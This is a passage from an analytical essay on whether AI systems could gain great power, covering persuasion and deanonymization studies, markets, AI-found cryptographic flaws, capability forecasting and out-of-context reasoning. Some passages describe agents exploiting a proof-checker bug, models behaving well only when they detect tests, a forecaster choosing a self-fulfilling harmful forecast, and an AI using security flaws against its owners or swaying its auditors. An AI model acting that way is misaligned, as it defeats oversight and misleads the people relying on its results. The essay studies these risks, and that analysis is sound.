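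Real errors would not be independent, since one false belief about a virus could distort hundreds of answers. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general bound, but they have to assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training could produce. Their proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or harms that a good reasoner could not anticipate from the available data.

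Nobody has yet shown that the full design works. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it with $40 million from donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would check what other companies' AI systems do and block dangerous actions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a longer-term plan to train the whole system from scratch. Bengio and colleagues list what rewriting the data must achieve but do not yet have a complete method for it.

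People could also turn the finished Predictor into an agent simply by asking it repeatedly which action was most likely to produce the result they wanted, and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not rule this out. Developers also train today's agents by rewarding them for their results in the world. The design gives up this method, but competitors will keep using it if Gwern is right about the economics.

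### Forecasts that change the outcome

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. Gwern points out that Google Maps and Waze only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic patterns change. If an app shows every driver that a side road is clear, the side road fills up. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes what it predicts.

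Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers leave their money in it and a 99% chance if they withdraw it. The customers trust an AI forecaster and will withdraw their money if it puts the chance of failure at 50% or more. A published forecast of 10% would be accurate, but so would a forecast of 99%, because it would lead the customers to withdraw their money. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.18 for the first forecast and 0.02 for the second. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore do better by publishing the second forecast, even though the bank would then almost certainly fail.

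Bengio's training rule removes this incentive, because the fate of the bank would never affect the Predictor's training. But the rule does not determine which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. The surrounding software could check the predicted effects of each and withhold the harmful one. Someone would then be choosing forecasts for their consequences, though by written criteria that other people could inspect. Updating the system would be harder, since any new data would come from a world that its earlier forecasts had influenced.

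### Knowledge at the world's own pace

Pinker's other objection applies to agents as well as to predictors. He thinks that people who fear a superintelligence are confusing it with Laplace's demon. In his view, a real system has to learn about one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and a faster computer does not speed up the tests. Reading the whole internet would not make it omniscient either, because the internet contains finite data. titotal's falling apple and Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing support this objection, since both show that even a lot of data may not answer a given question.

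In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked readers to imagine an AI that thought exactly like Einstein, only a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took about one year from then to reach special relativity and eleven to reach general relativity, and a thousandth of those times is roughly nine hours and four days.

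Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each additional bit doubles the number of theories, a search a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits longer. He also argued that particle accelerators and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world". He concluded that making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up science by the same factor.

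Aaronson replied to the first point in the comments that the machine he imagined already had Einstein's talent for finding good theories among the bad ones before it was sped up. This seems right, but Pinker's second point still holds, and Aaronson had partly conceded it. His fast Einstein could ask human physicists to do experiments but would have to wait for the results, and a one-year experiment would feel to it like a thousand years.

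Amdahl's law shows how much waiting for experiments limits the gains from faster thinking. If experiments take up 90% of a research project, infinitely fast thinking shortens the project by only a tenth. If they take up 10%, it could make the project ten times as fast. Einstein's work on general relativity was close to the second case, because he needed hardly any new measurements to develop the theory. A cancer drug trial is closer to the first, because measuring patients' survival takes years. Software is the most favourable field for a machine, because it can run many experiments in seconds.

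In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important tasks. He gave the example of a student who reaches the frontier of physics with 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make the student superhuman, because those books would mostly repeat the first 20. Lee therefore expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks. The AI proofs of 2026 went well beyond what mathematicians knew, though they required no new observations.

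Lee also points out that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't serve every purpose. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. He expects rocket companies to build the best AI for rockets, and armies to keep their knowledge of weapons away from a rogue AI, so power should remain widely spread. General systems weaken this argument, because a single model can contain knowledge of both literature and rockets. Lee's point about private knowledge is stronger, because much of it exists only in people's heads or in company databases, and a machine would have to buy, steal or rediscover it.

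The need for trial and error is another obstacle. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined an AI inventing tiny machines capable of taking over the world, and Lee expects that this would likewise take years of experiments and a lot of human help. Bostrom told him that a smarter designer could choose structures that work despite some uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click together without measuring. Prediction can reduce the number of trials. A model that ruled out 95% of Edison's materials in advance would have left him with 80 to test, but it would first have needed some information about filaments.

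Heylighen thinks that AI's recent progress may not be a reliable guide to its future progress, for a similar reason. People spent thousands of years observing the world and condensing what they found into texts, which AI systems then absorbed in a few years. Further knowledge has to come from interacting with the world, using instruments and hypotheses, and Heylighen argues that no AI can do this on its own. However, an agent that can hire people and pay for laboratory time doesn't have to do it on its own. It still has to wait for results, but it can run many experiments at once and use each result to choose the next.

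### From answers to finished work

Heylighen also cites early evidence that AI agents do much worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. They have improved very quickly at more ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how well agents do freelance projects that people had been paid for. The best agent at the time produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

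In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. To complete a freelance project, an agent must plan, carry out many steps and deliver something a client could use, so the result is good evidence that general systems can turn what they know into action.

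Agents still fail on most of the projects, which matters more for a long plan than for a single job. If a plan depended on five such projects, each with a 41.3% chance of success, it would work about 1.2% of the time. If the agent could recognise its failures and try each project up to three times, with the same chance every time, the plan would work about 32% of the time. An agent's ability to check its own work may therefore matter as much as its success rate on the first attempt.

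The projects also require only a computer, and in each one a client has already decided what the result should be. None involves an opponent trying to make the agent fail.

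## Power gained through persuasion, markets and computer security

According to the premise about great power, a machine's actions bring about major outcomes even when other people resist, so the best places to test it are those where people already compete. A machine or its owner could turn influence over people, profits in financial markets and access to computers into wider power.

### Finding the person behind an account

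Many people post online under invented names and assume that nobody will bother to find out who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify such people. In the best case, the system correctly identified 68% of people (its recall), and 90% of its guesses were right (its precision). For 1,000 people, this would mean 680 correct identifications, about 76 wrong ones, and no guess about the rest. An older method, once used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, identified almost nobody at the same precision.

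In one test, models with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own pages on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The researchers removed the links and other obvious clues before the test. The models correctly named 226 users and cost one to four dollars per profile. At that price, a government could investigate a million accounts for a few million dollars.

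The task gets harder only slowly as the number of possible matches grows. In another test, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. People who reveal more are easier to find. In a test using only comments about films, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people, since someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to stay anonymous. But the researchers judged that the models also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication.

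Lermen and colleagues point out that the models relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. The models did in minutes what might take a person hours, so this is mainly an example of power gained through speed rather than new insight. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes something closer to a hidden pattern. Many journals conceal authors' names from the experts who review their papers. The study found that short scientific texts contain signs of authorship that language models can use but human reviewers cannot reliably detect.

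The same technology can also help people stay anonymous. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 interview transcripts that an AI had already traced to their speakers. After standard software had removed names and similar details, AI systems could still identify between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. When another AI rewrote the revealing passages, the systems could identify at most seven, and the transcripts kept about three quarters of the information that researchers would want. However, rewriting protects only text that people have not yet published, because others may already have copies of what they published earlier.

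### Changing people's minds

Knowing who someone is might make them easier to persuade, but it does not give anyone control over them. Facebook Likes can reveal something about a person's politics and personality, and many people fear that an AI could use such information to find the one argument that works on each individual.

So far, personal information has made language models only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A typical conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side. Giving the model information such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their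 opinion added only 0.43 points.

The number of factual claims mattered much more. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. With that combination, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual six, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training had a larger effect. Ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

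In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm were 5.9 points less persuasive than the AI. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was, and none matched the AI's average.

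The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers later let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it kept a lead of about four points. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. The AI exploits the pattern that people find a larger number of claims more convincing. Any debater can understand this pattern, but people can't type fast enough to use it.

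Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 trials, about 40% of it remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people already sympathetic. Signing a petition also involves very little effort or risk,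 so an AI that is good at collecting signatures might be much worse at getting a soldier to disobey an order.

### The problem of getting a hearing

The researchers in these trials paid people to take part in a conversation. To study persuasion in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

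The secret campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, detected a small effect. The chatbot found a natural opening to raise the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered it. People who used this version of the chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A single open argument at the end of the study moved support for the payment by 21 points.

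People can resist open persuasion too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of 3,208 participants a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could also regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers, because even secret persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

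An effect of one point could decide a close election, but it would not let anyone govern a country whose people were determined to resist. Average effects may be the wrong measure, though, if a system needs to win over only one person, such as an engineer with the right password. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99%. But if each person is five times as likely to report the attempt as to give in, the chance of succeeding before the first report is about one in six.

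### Why profitable patterns disappear

A trader can make money without persuading anyone, and money can buy computers and pay staff. Suppose a certain share always costs £100 on Thursday and £102 on Friday. Someone who notices this can buy on Thursday and sell on Friday. But unlike predicting an eclipse, trading on this pattern changes it. Buying raises Thursday's price and selling lowers Friday's, so as the trader invests more or other people notice the pattern, the gap shrinks until it no longer covers the cost of trading.

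In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns for predicting share returns. Between the end of the original data and publication, profits were 26% lower than in the original data, perhaps because some of the patterns had been partly luck. After publication, they were 58% lower than in the original data. The further fall suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them.

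Before a pattern fades, its value depends on how much it improves predictions. In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of Claude Shannon's, showed that the number of bits a gambler saves by predicting better determines how fast their money can grow. For example, someone who is right about 55% of even-money bets saves about 0.0072 bits per bet compared with treating each one as a coin toss. If they always stake a tenth of their money, which is the best fraction, it will typically double for every bit they save, or about every 140 bets. At that rate, one pound would grow to more money than exists after 10,000 bets. Real traders never get near this rate of growth, because their trades become large enough to move the price.

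In *Financial Epiplexity*, the economist Miquel Noguer i Alonso extends this idea to traders with limited data and computing power. How far a strategy can outgrow the market is limited by how much the trader's data help to compress whatever the trader is predicting, minus the length of the model. The same market can therefore look like noise to one trader and contain usable patterns for another. A trader trying to predict a fall in share prices from past prices alone might find nothing, while one who could also process interest rates, credit markets, option prices and news might see how a crisis develops. This supports the premise about missed patterns, since a machine could find structure that its competitors lack the computing power to see.

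Noguer i Alonso also describes how the advantage ends. As competitors get more computing power, they find the same pattern, and the market price comes to reflect it. Each trade also reveals a little of the information behind it. Traders can end up in an arms race, spending more on computing just to keep up. Some rules may also take so long to find that the market changes first and makes them useless. His argument is theoretical, but its first part fits what McLean and Pontiff found.

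A few traders have kept their patterns secret for a long time. The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies, an American firm whose Medallion fund trades on statistical patterns found by computer. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reported that the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. The firm limited the fund to around $10 billion because larger trades would have reduced its profits. It is hard to tell how typical this is of computerized trading, because successful firms have reason to hide their methods and unsuccessful ones tend to close.

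The fund made its owners very rich, and some of them used the money to influence politics. Its founder, James Simons, became a major donor to the Democrats, and Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, became one to the Republicans. Their money gave them influence, but other people could spend money against them, as the two men did against each other. An AI that found a profitable pattern would be in a similar position, but it would also depend on a bank account that others could freeze.

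### Flaws that thought alone can find

A weakness in mathematics can be exploited repeatedly until people stop relying on the mathematics. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. For example, multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 takes a few seconds, but finding the two factors from 10,403 alone takes longer. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the same difficulty with numbers hundreds of digits long.

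A shortcut for undoing such a calculation is a pattern that can be found by thinking, without experiments on the outside world. A machine can make its own key, attack it and see at once whether the attack works. It can find and test flaws in software in much the same way. AI systems have proved many theorems under the same conditions.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two discoveries made with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages meant to be safe even from quantum computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model did the HAWK research in about 60 hours. The other was a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead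 of the usual ten. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

The two results also differ in how easy they are to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. A theoretical speed-up like the one for AES is harder to confirm. Even if a computer has checked the proof, an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

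A more serious announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along, and an intelligence agency could have known about them and kept quiet. British intelligence had its own version of RSA in 1973, four years before the public inventors announced theirs. But as far as the public record shows, people had missed these important patterns.

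The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. The companies told the US government before the public. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. But both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The two companies made such discoveries independently, which suggests that others could soon do the same.

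### How quickly defenders can respond

People already know how to respond to these weaknesses, because replacement standards exist. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI became good at codebreaking at about the best possible time, because the world is already changing its cryptography and can still reject weak candidates such as HAWK.

Installing the replacements everywhere takes longer than choosing them. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and each month owners fix half of those still vulnerable. After six months, 15,625 computers are still vulnerable, and an attacker may need only one. New cryptography also can't protect encrypted messages that someone recorded in 2020 and kept until they found a way to read them.

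Ordinary software flaws raise the same problem. AI can help defenders by finding flaws and drafting fixes, as it did for Linux, but the owner of each machine still has to install the fixes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (August 2026) reported that more than 100 companies had warned organisations that they had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Some of these companies sell security products or AI, so they may gain from the alarm, but they also see more attacks than most people do.

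The speed of the response is one of the main differences between the domains.

| Domain | What the system finds | What it needs from the outside world | How others can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Clues that connect two sets of writing | Text that people have already posted | Rewrite new text, but old posts remain |
| Persuasion | Claims and arguments that move people | Someone's attention, every time | Warn people, audit chatbots or stop listening |
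| Markets | Patterns in prices | A constant supply of new data | Trade on the same pattern, which shrinks the profit |
| Computer security | Flaws in code and mathematics | Almost nothing until the attack | Repair or replace systems, often over months or years |

A machine has the greatest advantage where it can make discoveries without new observations and its opponents are slow to adapt. Computer security meets both conditions, while markets meet neither very well because prices keep changing and competitors can respond within seconds. Persuasion falls in between, because people are slow to change their habits but can ignore a chatbot without understanding how it works.

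Breaking into a computer still falls well short of controlling a country. The owners can disconnect the machine, restore their data from a copy or go back to doing the work by hand. An attacker who wants lasting control has to keep preventing all of this. Causing destruction is easier, since a week without electricity could kill many people even if engineers then regained control of the whole grid. Of the three domains, security therefore best supports the premise about great power, and it supports the power to do damage better than the power to rule.

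### Whose power it is

In all these cases, people chose the task and received the results. Two companies and the US government know about the new cryptographic weaknesses, and they consulted each other about what to tell everyone else. Any power that comes from this knowledge is theirs, and the models that did the work have no more influence over the world than before.

Persuasive AI can give power to the people who use it or to those who supply it, a distinction Hackenburg and colleagues make in their study of debaters and canvassers. If only rich campaigns can afford the best systems, those campaigns will gain influence. If everyone can afford them, small charities may be able to compete with much larger organisations, but the companies that build the systems can still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could gain this kind of power without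 its AI having any goals of its own.

To hold power itself, an AI would have to use a discovery for a purpose its operators had not chosen, and continue after they tried to stop it. Trading profits would be of limited use, because the operators could close the account. Persuasion might help more. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it, and those people, unlike most voters, have to read what it writes.

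An owner's power could most easily become the AI's own in computer security. The systems that store a model's weights, limit what it can do and record its actions are all software, and they depend on cryptography. If an AI finds a flaw in such systems, its owners could use it against their rivals, but the AI could also use it against its owners.

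## Whether new abilities can be foreseen and contained

An AI that could break the software around it would be less dangerous if its owners knew, because they could repair the flaws first or keep the AI away from vulnerable systems. The last premise of the argument is that developers will not see such an ability coming, or will not be able to stop a system that has it. Evidence for one of these failures is often poor evidence for the other. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count unpredictability among the factors that worsen every other AI risk, because abilities often appear sooner than experts expect and safety measures then lag behind.

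### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which language models seemed to acquire an ability suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed almost completely at arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

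Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. The usual score for arithmetic gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When the team gave partial credit, the same family of models improved smoothly with size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

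For example, suppose a model completes a ten-step task only if it gets every step right, and each step independently has the same chance of success, p. The chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who scored only whole tasks would see almost no improvement as the model's accuracy on each step rose from 50% to 70%. At 60% accuracy per step, the model would more often than not fail every task in a 100-task test. As accuracy per step rose from 80% to 95%, the whole-task score would jump from 11% to 60%. Someone who scored each step would see steady progress and could have forecast the jump.

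People who use the models describe something similar. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that the best models of late 2025 had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder coding problems. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher likewise attributes the feeling of sudden progress partly to models becoming reliable enough to be useful.

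Schaeffer's result helps forecasters, but the jumps can still be dangerous. An attack on a computer network that fails at the ninth step may gain the attacker nothing, so an all-or-nothing score is often the right way to measure power. To forecast that score, developers have to know which task to worry about and divide it into steps they can test. They can do this for a known method of attack, but not for one based on a pattern that nobody has found yet.

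Some jumps have remained under better scoring. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with scores that change gradually. Genewein and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2026 and concluded only that at least some of the apparent jumps may be artefacts of measurement.

### Smooth averages

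Developers can forecast overall progress much better than single abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 150 for GPT-5 in August, 153 for Gemini 3 Pro in November and almost 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that rate of about 13 points a year, the best score would have reached about 167 by early November 2026. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about half a year earlier than the trend would have predicted.

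An error of half a year is not bad for such a simple method, but a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual skills. If 50 skills each went from useless to reliable within a single month, with one skill changing every month, the average would rise by exactly two percentage points a month, and anyone could predict it four years ahead. But the average would not show which skill comes next, and it would not reflect a dangerous skill that was not among the 50.

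The rate of progress has also changed before. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, although it found no acceleration on one of its four measures. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not concentrated on in their reinforcement learning. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, judged by how long they take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold in a year. Among newer models it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew more than tenfold in a year.

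A break in the trend can have an ordinary cause that becomes clear only later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates Epoch's index by company and shows that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attributed the second change to AI agents helping to develop AI, but the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that the reasoning technique had just reached another company. If so, someone who had understood the first break could have foreseen the second.

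A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain calculate has been falling seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of research took effect at once. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks that any more dramatic one should be accepted only if it is more convincing.

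Epoch's index shows no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers published on 5 December to explain the difference. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and a measure of single next-token predictions would not capture this. Researchers expected the measures to move together, and nobody is yet sure why they diverged.

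### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have revealed what the models could do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. This means that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40% to about 47%, which does not suggest that a model would start proving famous conjectures.

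Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.7, where the corresponding probability would be about 50%. The forecast gives no indication of what those capabilities would be.

The loss also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting the finished product would also require knowing what the developers were going to reward.

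### Facts that the data only imply

Developers can try to prevent a dangerous ability, rather than predict it, by deleting dangerous material from the training data. A model cannot repeat a recipe it has never read, but it might work the recipe out from other documents. This would be out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts that it inferred from scattered training documents and that do not appear in its prompt.

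*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements giving the distance between Paris, labelled only as "City 50337", and well-known cities, such as 16,900 kilometres to Sydney. They added small errors to the distances and used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the city, but a person with a globe could draw a circle around each known city and see where the circles met.

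The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about food, though its training had included none. When it had to pick a typical food of the city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57% on average.

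In another test, the models were trained on the results of single coin tosses and had to work out how often the coin landed heads. Their answers were often wrong, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time consistently gave more weight to 80%. This let the researchers tell whether a model had been trained on the 70% or the 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined evidence from many training examples.

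The effect was unreliable, varying a lot between training runs and with the wording of the question. The models could often state a simple rule such as "add 14" after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they had trouble with more complicated formulas. When two unnamed rules had produced the data, the models usually failed to identify both, though they still beat the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both, which suggests that the ability may grow with scale, although the two models may differ in other ways.

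*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) describes a related experiment in which models had to infer an explanation instead of a hidden fact. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross answered only "yes" or "no" and always chose the wrong one, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in one of these styles, as if it had written the replies, and asked the model its name.

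GPT-4o could infer the name Pangolin after seeing replies in German. It mostly failed with the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels actually made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". The smaller model struggled with all three names. Both models were better at describing a chatbot's behaviour than at naming it. One success out of three is a weak result, especially since replying in German is an obvious clue.

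In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A version already trained on the description of Axolotl adopted this style more strongly than one that was not. A model trained on text about how developers train and test AI might similarly use it to infer what its own training is meant to produce.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

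These experiments show why deleting a dangerous fact may not be enough. To hide the location of Paris, developers would have to delete every document that states it and every distance from which someone could calculate it, even though those distances are useful for other purposes. The experiment used about 5,000 distances for each city. If developers deleted 99% of them, about 50 would be left, and a person with a globe needs only three. A model may need many more, but Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few would be enough.

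Deletion still makes a dangerous task harder. Suppose a recipe depends on ten deleted facts, and a model can infer each one 56% of the time, the success rate in the city experiment. If the inferences are independent, it gets all ten right about 0.3% of the time. But this protection could fail as models improve, following the same pattern as the scores on the ten-step task. If later models inferred each fact 95% of the time, they would have the whole recipe about 60% of the time.

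This would also be hard to observe. When the team put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and did not let the model write out its reasoning, the model did worse than one trained on them. The useful inference apparently took place during training, when the model writes nothing for people to read. Developers would not find the hidden fact in any of the training documents, so they would have to know what to ask the finished model.

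### Predicting a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues write that nobody can at present say what a superintelligence would be able to do, such as whether it could make fusion power work or cure all kinds of diseases. Predictions that extend today's trends very quickly become uncertain. Another approach is to prove that some things are impossible, but such proofs tend to be less useful than they sound. For example, even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many positions, yet a program that uses good approximations can already beat any person.

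A useful proof would rule out good approximate solutions as well as exact ones, and theorists know much less about how to rule out approximations. It may even be impossible to know how good an approximation is without finding and testing it. This is because, according to the theory of compression, a program too short to reproduce some data exactly may still reproduce them roughly, and no general method can determine in advance how closely.

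The number of pieces in a disc, which runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 and so on, is a small example. Doubling is a shorter rule than the true one and gives the first five terms exactly, but its sixth term is 3% too high and its tenth is twice the right number. Nobody could predict these errors from the length of the rule. Genewein and colleagues think the same uncertainty applies to what future AI systems will be able to predict, because predicting is equivalent to compressing.

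They don't conclude that a superintelligence's abilities are completely unpredictable. They recommend measuring first and using theory as a supplement. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of smaller models, have predicted the performance of much larger models of the same family well, though they have failed in other settings. But a scaling law can only predict results on a test that already exists.

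### The limits of testing

Writing good tests is becoming harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues note that models are approaching the top score on many tests. Once a model exceeds human level, testers can no longer compare its answers with those of experts, and they might even fail to recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only ordinary tasks.

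Automated tests also look mainly for behaviour that their designers anticipated. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and others in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some other agents objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They could not stop the cheating because the researchers had given them no way to punish it or to reach a person. The study suggests that AI systems could help to catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for, as long as they can report it and do not join in.

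A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. Here the model uses abduction to infer its own situation from clues in the prompt. A model that recognised a test of its behaviour could behave well only during the test, so good results would reveal little about how it would behave elsewhere.

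### Stopping a system nobody fully understands

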